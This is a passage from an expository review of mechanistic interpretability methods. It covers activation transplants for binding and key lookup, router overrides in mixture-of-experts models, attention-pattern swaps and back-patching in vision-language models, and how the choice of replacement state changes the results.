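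In the smallest Gemma model, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism predicted. The model therefore seems to represent positions in the middle of the list only roughly.

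The other two mechanisms mattered more in the middle of the list. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it came first, as expected from the direction of attention. Earlier studies had found strong evidence for a positional mechanism in lists of two or three groups. Lists that short have almost no middle, so those studies couldn't have shown that the positional mechanism is weak there.

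To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple model of the score *Y* for the item in group *i*:

*Y*_*i* = *w*_pos · *N*(*i*; *i*_P, σ²) + *w*_lex · [*i* = *i*_L] + *w*_ref · [*i* = *i*_R]

Here *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms predict. *N* is a bell curve centred on *i*_P. Its width σ and the weights of the lexical and reflexive terms vary with position. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

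They ran 150 interventions for each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of predicted groups and used 70% of the combinations for fitting. The combined model's predictions had an average agreement of 95% with the network's probabilities. A model with only an exact position scored 44%, below the 50% from giving every item the same probability. Keeping all three mechanisms but replacing the bell curve with an exact position gave 85%.

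The 95% measures the similarity between two probability distributions (Jensen–Shannon similarity), not the share of answers the model predicted correctly. It comes from the smallest Gemma model on one task, though a second model and other tasks showed similar trends. Each distribution is an average over 150 interventions, which hides any variation between prompts with the same combination.

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

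### Telling a pointer from a finished answer

The original pairs still cannot distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer "pie", because both predict "pie". The results for the reflexive mechanism could therefore mean that the activation already contained the answer.

To separate these two explanations, the researchers changed the donor prompt so that its answer did not appear in the recipient's prompt. In the example, the donor prompt is now about Ann loving cod. A transplanted state that holds the finished answer should still produce "cod", but one that holds a pointer should fail, because the recipient's prompt doesn't contain that word.

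The transplant did fail at the layer used in the main experiments, but it could also have failed because the model suppresses any answer that isn't in its prompt. To check, the researchers repeated the copy one layer later, and the model gave the donor's answer even though that word wasn't in the recipient's prompt. Since the model could produce an answer missing from its prompt, the earlier activation most likely held a pointer and the later one held the answer itself. The test used the smallest Gemma model and questions whose answer comes first in its group, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest.

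### Hybrid models and computed keys

A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token, instead of looking back at every earlier token as attention does. A hybrid model combines the two kinds of layer and usually has far fewer attention layers than an ordinary transformer. In Nemotron-H-8B, a hybrid from Nvidia, only 4 of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens use attention.

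Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied where hybrids look up facts, using questions that require two steps. For example, given that the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model is asked where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to work out her name and then use it to find the place. Kale and colleagues call the name a key, which is different from the key of an attention head.

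Their test, which they call a crossed assay, again gives each explanation its own answer. In the donor, the ball belongs to Alice, and the fact that Alice is in the office is in row 14 of the prompt. The recipient asks about a pen, and its normal answer is "bedroom". It also places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, with Bob's fact in row 14. After the researchers copy the donor's last-token activation into the recipient, the possible answers are:

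| What the activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | office |
| The key, Alice | garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | kitchen |
| None of these (reference) | hall |

The names and places are for readability. In most of these tests, the actual prompts contained 17 facts about arbitrary codes and numbers.

As in an answer margin, subtracting a reference answer cancels any change that all the places share. Let Δ(*c*) be the change in the logit of answer *c* after the transplant. The three effects are

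key effect κ = Δ(garden) − Δ(hall)

position effect π = Δ(kitchen) − Δ(hall)

donor-answer effect α = Δ(office) − Δ(hall)

Suppose the transplant raises garden by 1.5, kitchen by 0.7, and hall and office by 0.4 each. Subtracting the reference of 0.4 gives a key effect of 1.1, a position effect of 0.3, and a donor-answer effect of zero. Without that subtraction, the position effect would appear to be 0.7 and the donor-answer effect 0.4, so the activation would seem to carry part of the finished answer.

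Garden, kitchen and hall also rotate among the key, position and reference answers to counterbalance any general preference for one place. The main experiments used 200 generated stories.

At the input to Nemotron-H's last attention layer, the key effect was 1.13 logits and the position effect was 0.36. The transplant therefore multiplied the odds of the key's answer against the reference by about 3.1, and the odds of the row's answer by about 1.4. In Granite-H, a hybrid from IBM, the effects were 1.07 and 0.25. The activation in both models carried information about both the key and the position, but mostly the key. But in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, the two effects were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.87.

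The result also depends on the layer. Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at every layer of twelve models, on one or two tasks each. In all 23 cases, the key effect was largest just before the layer where the donor-answer effect rose most. Copying the activation from after that layer produced a smaller key effect and a larger donor-answer effect. So an activation that carries a key at one layer may carry a finished answer at the next, as in the "cod" experiment.

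After this layer, a linear probe could still recover the key from the activation in 62% to 86% of stories, compared with 33% by chance. But in the three hybrids where this was also the last attention layer, the key effect had disappeared completely, so the remaining layers no longer used the key to find the answer in this test.

### Rebinding, row mismatch and causal scrubbing

Kale and colleagues checked the key explanation in three further ways, including a rebinding test and a row-mismatch test. In the rebinding test, they kept the donor's activation the same but changed Alice's location in the recipient. If the activation carries her name, the answer should be her new location. In the row-mismatch test, they made the key and the row pointer lead to different places.

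Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which property of an activation matters. The experimenter replaces the activation with one from another input that shares this property but differs in other respects. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay much the same. In an ordinary interchange intervention, the experimenter instead changes the property and expects a different answer.

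Kale and colleagues replaced each donor activation with one from a donor that shared only the key, only the answer or only the row. The table shows the results for three hybrids. Its first two rows show how often the key's answer ranked first among seven candidates (chance is 14%). The other rows show the factor by which the key's answer rose relative to the recipient's other candidates.

| Test | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron 3 Nano |
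|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding | 86% | 71% | 67% |
| Row mismatch | 39% | 35% | 28% |
| Scrubbing, same key only | ×3.42 | ×3.18 | ×3.29 |
| Scrubbing, same answer only | ×0.62 | ×0.62 | ×0.61 |
| Scrubbing, same row only | ×0.47 | ×0.51 | ×0.52 |

The results of all three tests favour the key, but the row-mismatch results are much weaker. When the question began directly from the key, Nemotron-H picked the right answer 98.8% of the time, compared with 39% after the transplant. The transplant clearly shifts the answer towards the key's place, but it often does not overcome the competing information in the recipient.

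The scrubbing factors below 1 are expected if the key matters. A donor that shares only the row has a different key, so it promotes a different place and lowers the original one by comparison. These factors show that the row alone can't reproduce the effect of the transplant. The row pointer still had a small positive effect in the crossed assay, so these factors don't mean it has none.

A weakness of causal scrubbing is that a hypothesis can pass by including too many properties. In the extreme case, the replacement must match the original in every respect, so nothing changes. Kale and colleagues largely avoid this problem by testing three narrow hypotheses against each other.

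### The source of the key in hybrid models

Attention heads perform most of the lookup. Kale and colleagues used path patching to show that eight heads in Nemotron-H could reproduce almost all of the key effect. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from the donor prompt, most of the effect disappeared. The heads must therefore retrieve the answer from the facts in the recipient prompt rather than just pass on an answer from the donor.

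To find out what supplies the key to these heads, the researchers used two donors that had the same answer in the same row but different keys, Alice and Bob. They ran the Alice donor with some of its recurrent layers' outputs replaced by the Bob donor's, then transplanted the resulting activation into the recipient. If those outputs carry the key, the recipient should look up Bob's place instead of Alice's.

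They measured two shares:

Bob's share = (key effect for Bob after the swap)/(key effect from Bob's own activation)

Alice's share = (key effect for Alice after the swap)/(key effect from Alice's own activation)

Bob's share is 0 and Alice's is 1 if the swap does nothing, and the reverse if it replaces the key completely. The selected layers had raised the key effect most in a separate profile of the network. The matched controls were an equal number of nearby recurrent layers that had contributed almost nothing.

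| Model | Selected layers, Bob | Selected layers, Alice | Matched layers, Bob | Matched layers, Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Granite-H | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

In every model, swapping the selected layers' outputs weakened the lookup of Alice and partly created a lookup of Bob, but the two changes were often unequal. In Granite-H, the swap removed nearly all of Alice's lookup but created only 17% of Bob's. This suggests that the heads require these outputs to look up Alice, but also require something else to look up Bob.

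The Nemotron-H results illustrate why both shares are worth reporting. By Bob's share alone, the selected layers had barely more effect than the controls (0.31 against 0.26). Alice's share differed greatly between the two, even allowing for its wide 95% interval of about ±0.20 with the selected layers.

General damage to the activation from the swap is unlikely to explain the removal of Alice's lookup. To check this, the researchers swapped outputs between donors that had the same key but different answers, and almost all of the lookup survived in every model.

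### Changing a fact in a recurrent memory

Between two and eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer in the hybrids that Kale and colleagues examined. These layers can't use attention to look back at the prompt, but they may be able to find a fact in their own memories. Most of the models use a type of recurrent layer called Mamba-2, whose memory *m* changes with each token *t*:

*m*_*t* = *a*_*t* *m*_*t*−1 + *B*_*t* *x*_*t*ᵀ

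*y*_*t* = *m*_*t*ᵀ *C*_*t*

The layer stores the value *x*_*t* under the address *B*_*t*, while *a*_*t* makes older entries fade. It then reads from the memory *m* with the query *C*_*t* to produce *y*_*t*. Values contribute more to *y*_*t* when their addresses match the query. Replacing *m* therefore changes the stored facts without changing that layer's query.

In this experiment, the recipient prompt has a question about Alice's ball. Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall. The replacement memories come from two other prompts, both with a question about Carol's cup and the answer "hall". One has the same locations as the recipient, and the other swaps Alice's and Bob's. The researchers installed each memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer and compared the results. If these layers look up Alice's location, the memory from the swapped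 prompt should make "kitchen" more likely. If they only copy the finished answer from the memory prompt, "hall" should become more likely instead.

The exchange raised the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" in four of the seven hybrids tested. It multiplied them by 2.7 in Nemotron-H, 1.7 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, 1.5 in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 1.3 in Nemotron 3 Nano. "Kitchen" also gained on "hall" in all four. In Nemotron-H, exchanging two places that the question didn't depend on changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

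In a further test on two of the models, the right name and the place stored with it were in a new row, and the name's old row held a different place. The place stored with the name gained 1.9 times as much as the other place in Nemotron-H and 1.4 times as much in Granite-4.0-H-Small. This is good evidence that the layers look up the name rather than simply reading a fixed position.

The swap usually didn't change the top answer, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" several logits ahead. If "garden" were ahead by 4 logits, reducing its odds by a factor of 2.7 would take them from about 55 to 1 to about 20 to 1. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which the place in the new memory became the top answer rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H but only 1.4 points in Nemotron 3 Nano, so the importance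 of this second lookup varies a lot between models.

Three hybrids showed no effect. One was RecurrentGemma-9B, whose memory has no addresses of this kind. The other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, do have Mamba-2 memories. Nvidia made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which showed the effect, by shrinking the 12B model, which didn't. The effect also disappeared in Nemotron-H when the facts were about room numbers instead of places. A model with a memory that could support a lookup therefore won't necessarily use it, even for a very similar task.

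### When a transplant fails

A model may have information that it can't use where needed. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, tested this with spatial problems. For example, a model is shown a room, given a description of two changes to the objects in it, and asked how many chairs there are after the changes. Qwen3.5-9B reported the initial state correctly in 100 of 160 cases when asked directly, but it got the final state wrong in 50 of these 100. It solved all 50 when the prompt stated the initial state.

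In problems about spatial relations, adding the right word to the prompt wasn't enough for the 9B model. It was right in 37 of 47 cases when the prompt gave the relation as the initial state, but in only 9 when the prompt included the same relation and marked it as irrelevant. The 4B model didn't show this benefit.

If the model stores the initial state in one activation, copying that activation into another run should change the final answer in a predictable way. Zhang and Lu tried this in Qwen3.5-9B at eight blocks and three prompt positions. The predicted answer appeared in none of the 16 pairs in any of the 24 settings. They also ran controls that used the recipient's own activation or a random donor's.

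This makes it unlikely that any of the 24 tested locations reliably determines the answer on its own. With only 16 pairs, though, the true success rate in a given setting could be as high as about 20%. The information could also be spread over several locations, or later layers could recover the old state from parts of the prompt that the transplant did not change. The paper's example pair is a symbolic program, not an image, so the result may not explain the failures on visual problems.

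Counting top answers can also miss a partial effect that the answer margin would show. It would have missed the partial effect of the memory swap in Nemotron-H.

The result of a transplant can also depend on the method of intervention. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes experiments that showed a vision-language model pictures of national flags, changed the parts of its internal state that represented the country, and then asked it about the country or its capital. At least one method also redirected the answer about the capital, but the results varied between methods. A transplant may therefore fail because of the chosen intervention, even if the model uses the information.

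The "cod" transplant also failed, but its failure was much more informative because the pointer explanation predicted it and the same procedure succeeded one layer later. Controls with a random donor can show whether an arbitrary replacement changes the answer, but not that the right replacement would have worked.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise null result. The paper distinguishes what a model believes from how much evidence it treats that belief as having. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. But if that toss is heads, the first person should raise their estimate to 60% and the second to only about 51%, assuming both initially considered every possible bias of the coin equally likely.

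To measure this difference, Li and colleagues show the model *m* new tosses and fit the equation

new prediction = *c* + *a* · (old share of heads) + *S* · (new share of heads)

They define the weight of the old belief as *w* = *m* · *a*/*S*, the number of new tosses that belief is worth. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, *m* is 16, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64, which correctly matches the number of earlier tosses.

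The researchers then tried to transfer the weight a model gives a record of 64 tosses to a record of 8. They copied the activations at the last one or four positions of the long record, over a band of middle layers, into the short one. Qwen3.8-27B, which has both attention and recurrent layers, gave the long record the weight of 21 tosses. It gave the short record the weight of 2.0 tosses after a sham transplant, 2.1 after a one-position transplant, and 1.8 after a four-position transplant. Even at the upper end of the 95% intervals, the transplant closed less than 2% of the gap.

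Copying four positions did transfer a little of the content, since it moved the model's current prediction 10% to 14% of the way towards the donor's, but it transferred no detectable weight.

The evidence from the other models is weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transplant also left the weight close to its sham value, but Li and colleagues give only point estimates. Copying four positions erased about half of the recipient's own content, so it was far from a clean replacement. Qwen3-8B can't be used to test the idea, because its record of 64 tosses had no more effect than its record of 8.

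An intervention can also succeed at first without having the lasting effect of real evidence. Li and colleagues added a vector to the activations at the end of a record of coin tosses to make the model predict more heads or more tails. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the prediction by as much as switching between two real records did. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained, compared with 42% for a real record. A neutral passage of the same length didn't remove the vector's effect. In Qwen3.8-27B, a similar change lasted as well as one from a real record. The first answer after an intervention therefore can't show whether the new belief will behave like one the model formed from evidence.

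Li and colleagues propose that these models re-read the earlier text to recover a count of the evidence, rather than storing the count. In one test, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from all later positions in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations at the other 16 tosses had already formed while the first 48 were visible, but the model kept only 34% of the content and 29% of the weight. If this explanation is right, copying the last few positions fails because the recipient still has a record of only 8 tosses to re-read. The transplant would then have missed information that the model uses, which is spread across the whole record.

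## Changing the route while the input stays the same

An experimenter can keep the input the same and force the network to process it differently. This is the reverse of a transplant, which changes the content on one route and lets the network process it as usual. A simple way to change the route is to move a paragraph within a prompt. Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct way, because they assign a route to every token and an experimenter can override it.

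### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer has its experts in place of the usual multilayer perceptron. It processes each token in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the hidden state *h*, the activation that enters the layer, by a matrix *R*. This gives one score per expert, *r* = *R* *h*.
2. The layer selects the *k* experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into gate weights that add up to 1. The weight of expert *j* is *g*_*j* = e^(*r*_*j*) / Σ e^(*r*), where the sum runs over the selected experts.
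4. Each selected expert processes *h*, and the layer adds the weighted total *y* = Σ *g*_*j* *f*_*j*(*h*) to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2. The layer selects the first two experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an experimenter adds 8 to the last score, it becomes 7, and the layer selects the fourth expert along with the first. The fourth expert's weight is 0.993, so it almost entirely determines the layer's output.

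### What the router can read

The router's scores depend on only part of the hidden state. Suppose *h* is (3, 1, 5), and the router scores one expert by the first number and another by the second. Changing the 5 to −5 does not change the scores, though both experts would receive the new number.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this to split each hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

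*h* = *h*_visible + *h*_blind, with *R* *h*_blind = 0

The control signal is the part of the hidden state that the router can read, and the content is the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, the hidden state has 2,048 dimensions. The router has one row of weights per expert, so it can read at most 128 of those dimensions.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on both parts in six models. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as expected, but predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time. The blind part also held most of the information about a token's language, identity and position. Its size may explain some of this, since it has 15 times as many dimensions as the visible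 part in Qwen.

Another comparison is harder to explain by size. Ye and colleagues clustered tokens separately by the blind part and the visible part across nine layers of gpt-oss-20b, then drew ten tokens from each cluster. Samples from the blind-part clusters contained 1.1 different tokens on average, so they were mostly repeats of one word. Samples from the visible-part clusters contained 4.3, often with similar meanings in different languages. The router seems to respond to something more abstract than the word itself.

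The distinction between control and content is exact for one router at one layer, but it doesn't extend much further. The next router's choice can depend on information that doesn't affect this one, so the same information can be content at one layer and control at the next. An experimenter can change the content without changing this layer's route, but changing the control part to alter the route also changes the experts' input, because the experts process both parts. Ye and colleagues suggest that changing the control signal could redirect tokens without corrupting their content, but they leave open whether the separation holds in the model's behaviour.

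In ordinary use, the route never varies independently of the hidden state. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove a bound on how far apart two tokens' router scores can be, which implies that tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. Similar scores don't imply similar hidden states, however, because two states that differ only in parts the router ignores get identical scores. They conclude that experts specialise because of how the model arranges its hidden states, and that the router adds no further specialisation. Records of which experts a model used on different inputs therefore can't separate the effect of content from the effect of route, so an experimenter has to override the router to separate them.

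### Forcing a colon onto another route

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, changed the route by adjusting the router's scores directly and leaving the hidden state alone. To find the route for a particular use of a token, they ran a few examples through Qwen3-30B-A3B and took the most common top expert at each layer as the target. They then added a constant, usually 8, to the target's score and let the router choose the other seven experts. As a control, they added the same constant to the score of a randomly chosen expert at each layer.

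Athmaram and colleagues' clearest example is the colon, which introduces a type in Python code ("total: int") and separates hours from minutes in a clock time ("09:30"). They forced type-annotation colons onto the clock-time route in layers 8 to 39 and let the model continue writing. The share of digits in its output rose from 0.087 to 0.792. With a random route, the share was 0.018.

The reported 44-fold increase is relative to the random route, which suppressed digits. Relative to the unaltered model, the increase is about ninefold, which is still large. But the model didn't write clock times. One continuation was "188108824081", so the forced route made digits likely without making the model treat the colon as part of a time.

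Much of the effect also comes from the model's own output. Forcing the route for only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.21, and forcing it for the first four tokens raised the share to 0.60. Each digit the model writes becomes part of the input for the next token. The input is therefore the same only for the first token, and the figure of 0.792 combines the effects of the route and the new text.

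Routes for topics had a much weaker effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion route from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as with a random route, and words on a second, held-out list became 12.4 times as probable. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model wasn't simply repeating the words that defined the route. But the total probability of religion words was still under 1%, and the generated text hardly changed.

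Of the nine topics tested, only religion and money had strong effects; law had a weak effect, and the other six had no reliable effect. Forcing the nature route even made nature words less likely and multiplied the odds of religion words by about 5. One possible reason is that a single expert serves many narrow, unrelated topics, as *RouterInterp* (2026) argues. An expert often used for nature words may have other functions too, and the label "nature route" only describes how the experimenters found it.

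### The expert and its gate weight

The bias changes the target expert's weight as well as whether it is selected. The top expert in Qwen normally has a gate weight of about 0.42, but the bias raises the target expert's weight to about 0.96. That leaves the other seven experts sharing 0.04 instead of the usual 0.58. So the model might be responding to the loss of nearly everything else the layer computes.

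The weight clearly matters. With a bias of 6, the target was already the top expert at every steered layer, but raising the bias to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

Athmaram and colleagues ran two kinds of test of whether the choice of expert matters too. In one, they applied the full bias to other experts that were similar to the religion experts in either how often the model used them or the size of their output. Biasing the religion experts raised the probability of religion words 3.7 times as much as biasing the experts with similar use, and 6.6 times as much as biasing those with similar output size. On the held-back list, the factors were 7.4 and 1.5. The weights are equally extreme in these comparisons, so the difference must come from which experts received them.

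In the other test, the experimenters set the expert's weight themselves. The layer then rescaled the weights, so the expert's actual weight was higher than intended. The table shows the probability of religion words relative to the unaltered model.

| Intended weight | Actual weight | Religion words | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.55 | ×3.45 | 1.44 to 9.82 |
| 0.125 | 0.27 | ×0.95 | 0.49 to 1.81 |

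Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the expert's identity sets the direction of the effect and its weight sets the size. This is a fair summary, but the evidence at natural weights is limited. The top expert's natural weight of 0.42 falls between the two weights actually used, one of which produced an effect and one of which did not. On the held-back word list, the effect at the higher weight was not statistically significant.

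An uncontrolled weight can give misleading results, as it did in OLMoE, another open model. OLMoE doesn't rescale its gate weights to add up to 1, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the clock-time route had no effect on the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its usual level, the share rose from 0.043 to 0.281. Only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

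### What happens after the first forced layer

Athmaram and colleagues argue that each expert receives the same input, so any change in the output comes from the choice of experts. This is true only at the first layer they alter. If the usual output of that layer is *y* and the forced output is *y*′, the state passed on changes from *h* + *y* to *h* + *y*′. The next layer's attention heads, router and experts all receive this new state. The router may then choose different experts for its seven free places, and the altered activations can also affect later tokens through attention.

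Forcing a route over 16 layers therefore keeps the input the same only at the first layer. From the second layer on, each forced choice acts on content that the earlier choices have changed. The whole intervention causes the final effect, but that effect can't be divided into the effects of individual routing choices on unchanged content.

An experimenter can keep the input fixed by stopping the computation early. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) does this with a model whose routers read a separate routing state in addition to the hidden state. The test weakens the routing state's influence on one router, reruns that router alone, and records whether the two experts it selects change. Nothing passes to later layers, so changed inputs don't confound the comparison, but the test can't show whether the change would affect the model's answer.

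Forcing a route also can't show that the model relies on that route when it chooses its own. Athmaram and colleagues compared removing one target expert that the model had selected itself with removing a matched expert. For religion, the difference in the probability of the topic's words was −0.09 percentage points (interval −0.43 to 0.24). The target expert may not have mattered much, or other experts may have compensated for its removal.

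*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) did find that blocking an expert had an effect, in models of 76 to 84 million parameters with very simple experts. Blocking one expert associated with places lowered the probability of place words by 23%, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. This control is weak because each layer has 1,024 experts and selects 4 at a time, so a random expert would almost never have been in use. Blocking another expert that the model had selected would be a fairer comparison.

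### Where attention reads and what it reads

Changing the route is cleaner in an attention head. The head's output is α*V*, where α is its pattern of attention weights and *V* is its values, so an experimenter can combine the pattern from one run with the values from another.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, tested this in two looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. One was a small model that follows arrows from node to node in a graph. The other was Ouro-2.6B, a language model that read about people passing on a letter and had to say who held it after a given number of transfers.

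As in the binding experiments, each possibility predicts a different answer. Using names for readability, suppose the last transfer is from Cara to Dan in the donor and from Ann to Ben in the recipient, whose text also contains a transfer from Cara to Eve. Normally, the answer is Dan for the donor and Ben for the recipient. If the donor's pattern makes the recipient read the entry for Cara, the answer should be Eve, which neither run normally gives. If the head's whole output carries over to the recipient, the answer should be Dan.

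| What comes from the donor | Predicted answer | Graph model | Ouro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | Eve | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Pattern and values | Dan | 80.9% | 93.8% |

Swapping the pattern alone usually redirected the model to a different fact in its own input. Wu and colleagues changed one head in the graph model and 16 in Ouro, and they chose the heads on separate data. The 77.8% success rate for the graph model covers only cases where the model had represented both the current and next node correctly before the swap.

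In a further experiment, both runs had the same graph and starting state. Wu and colleagues had trained two small linear layers that adjust the state before the next loop, one to make the model advance by one step and the other by two. They then exchanged the patterns in the second layer between the runs, while each run kept its own values. Two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9% in the one-step run, and one-step answers rose from 0.5% to 78.5% in the two-step run.

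The importance of the values differed between the models. In Ouro, copying only the patterns from an adjusted run into an unadjusted one gave 248 correct answers out of 256, and copying only the values gave none. The full adjustment gave 251, and the unadjusted run gave none. In the graph model, copying the patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for the full adjustment, so the adjustment must also work in other ways there.

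A pattern also depends on content. The donor's pattern points to Cara's entry because of the text in the donor's input, so copying the pattern transfers that location to the recipient. The location makes sense there only because the two inputs line up position by position.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how cues in a prompt influence answers by swapping patterns between two versions of a model that read identical prompts. Replacing the patterns in the middle layers scored 0.61 to 0.73 across two model families on a measure of transfer where 0 means no effect. Sets of layers outside the proposed mechanism scored −0.29 to 0.14. Two randomly chosen sets that contained one particular earlier layer scored about as high as the middle layers. This broke a rule the experimenters had set in advance, so they had to treat that layer as a separate part of the mechanism.

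Experimenters can also change only part of an attention pattern. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) recalculates one head's attention scores for the image using the donor's keys, and keeps the recipient's query, values and scores for the text. This still changes the head's total attention weight on the text, because the weights on the image and text must add up to 1.

An ordinary interchange intervention changes the pattern and the values together. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that this can be a particular problem when an experimenter swaps only one direction within an activation. Suppose the attention score depends on the direction *a* = (1, 0), and the donor differs from the recipient by Δ = (0, 1). Replacing the whole activation changes the score by *a* · Δ = 0. Swapping only along the diagonal *d* = (1, 1)/√2 changes it by

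(*a* · *d*)(*d* · Δ) = (1/√2)(1/√2) = ½

The partial swap therefore attracts attention that the full swap would not. If the answer changes, *d* may appear to carry the relevant content when the swap has instead altered the route. Freezing the attention weights as they were before the swap removes this effect and leaves only the effect that passes through the value vectors.

### Sending an image through earlier layers again

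Researchers can also change the length of a route. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving images extra processing in three vision-language models would reduce the gap between the models' accuracy on pictures and on text. They used five tasks that can be given in either form, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words.

The experimenters first looked for the components that mattered most for each version of a task, one with a picture and one with a list. The components that processed the picture were almost entirely different from those that processed the list. The components that processed the question overlapped by only about 12%, even though the question was the same. But exchanging the question components between the two versions caused little loss, so different components seemed to do the same job. Exchanging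 the components that processed the picture and the list worked no better than using random ones.

The image's activations gradually became more like those of the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after information from the image had already reached the positions where the model produces its answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ran the model once, saved the image activations from a late layer, and ran it again with these in place of the image activations at an earlier layer. This interchange intervention, which they call back-patching, uses the same input for donor and recipient but copies the activations to a different depth.

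Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-7B-VL on recalling facts to 17.8 for Pixtral-12B on judging the mood of a scene. Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each model and task and reported the best, so these averages may be somewhat too high. They also found gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard image question set, again after a search over layers.

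The improvement may occur because the later layers receive a more text-like version of the image in time to use it, or simply because the model does more computation. To separate these explanations, Nikankin and colleagues applied the same treatment to the text prompts, which can't become more text-like. The gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of the settings. This favours the first explanation, but the text prompts often had less room to improve. On arithmetic, for example, two of the three models were already 99% accurate with text.

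The picture is the same in both runs, but the earlier layer receives a different state, just as the second layer does after a forced choice of expert. When Nikankin and colleagues repeated the procedure, accuracy fell after the first round and kept falling with each further round in all but one combination of model and task. They think the activations became less and less like those the earlier layers had learned to process.

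## Choosing the replacement input or state

A swap measures the difference between two contents, so the result depends on the replacement as much as on the original. In the four-cell example, the cello video had a margin of 3.0 in favour of "yes" for the question about a cello sound, and giving it the trumpet's sound lowered the margin to 0.4. Suppose a silent soundtrack would have lowered it to 1.8. The effect of the swap then has two parts:

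3.0 − 0.4 = (3.0 − 1.8) + (1.8 − 0.4) = 1.2 + 1.4

Muting the video and swapping in the trumpet both give correct results, but they measure different effects. Muting only removes the support that the cello's sound gives to "yes", which has an effect of 1.2. Swapping in the trumpet also adds evidence against "yes", which brings the effect to 2.6.

### Five kinds of replacement

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
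|---|---|---|
| Zero, or no input | Does the model need anything on this route? | Perhaps no real input produces this state |
| Random noise | Does the model need this information intact? | The result depends on the amount of noise |
| Average over many inputs | What does this input's content add to what is typical? | The average may resemble no real input |
| Content from an unrelated input (shuffled) | Does it matter that the content belongs to this input? | It differs in many respects at once |
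| Content from a matched input | Does this one difference matter? | The result covers only that difference |

Replacing a component's output with zero often gives the next layer values outside its usual range. Suppose the output is always between 5 and 7, and the next layer subtracts 6 from it, so that it normally works with numbers between −1 and 1. Replacing the output with zero would give −6 after the subtraction, while replacing it with its average would give a number within that range.

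Kale and colleagues tried both replacements in Nemotron-H, the hybrid model from the binding experiments. Five recurrent layers follow its last attention layer. Replacing their outputs at the final token with zeros lowered accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, from 69.8% to 50.7%, but replacing them with averages from other prompts lowered it by only 2.5 points. These layers therefore look nearly eight times as important when zeros are used. For five earlier recurrent layers, the losses were 37.5 points with zeros and 7.6 with averages. The earlier layers matter more under both methods, but the estimated importance of each group depends on the replacement.

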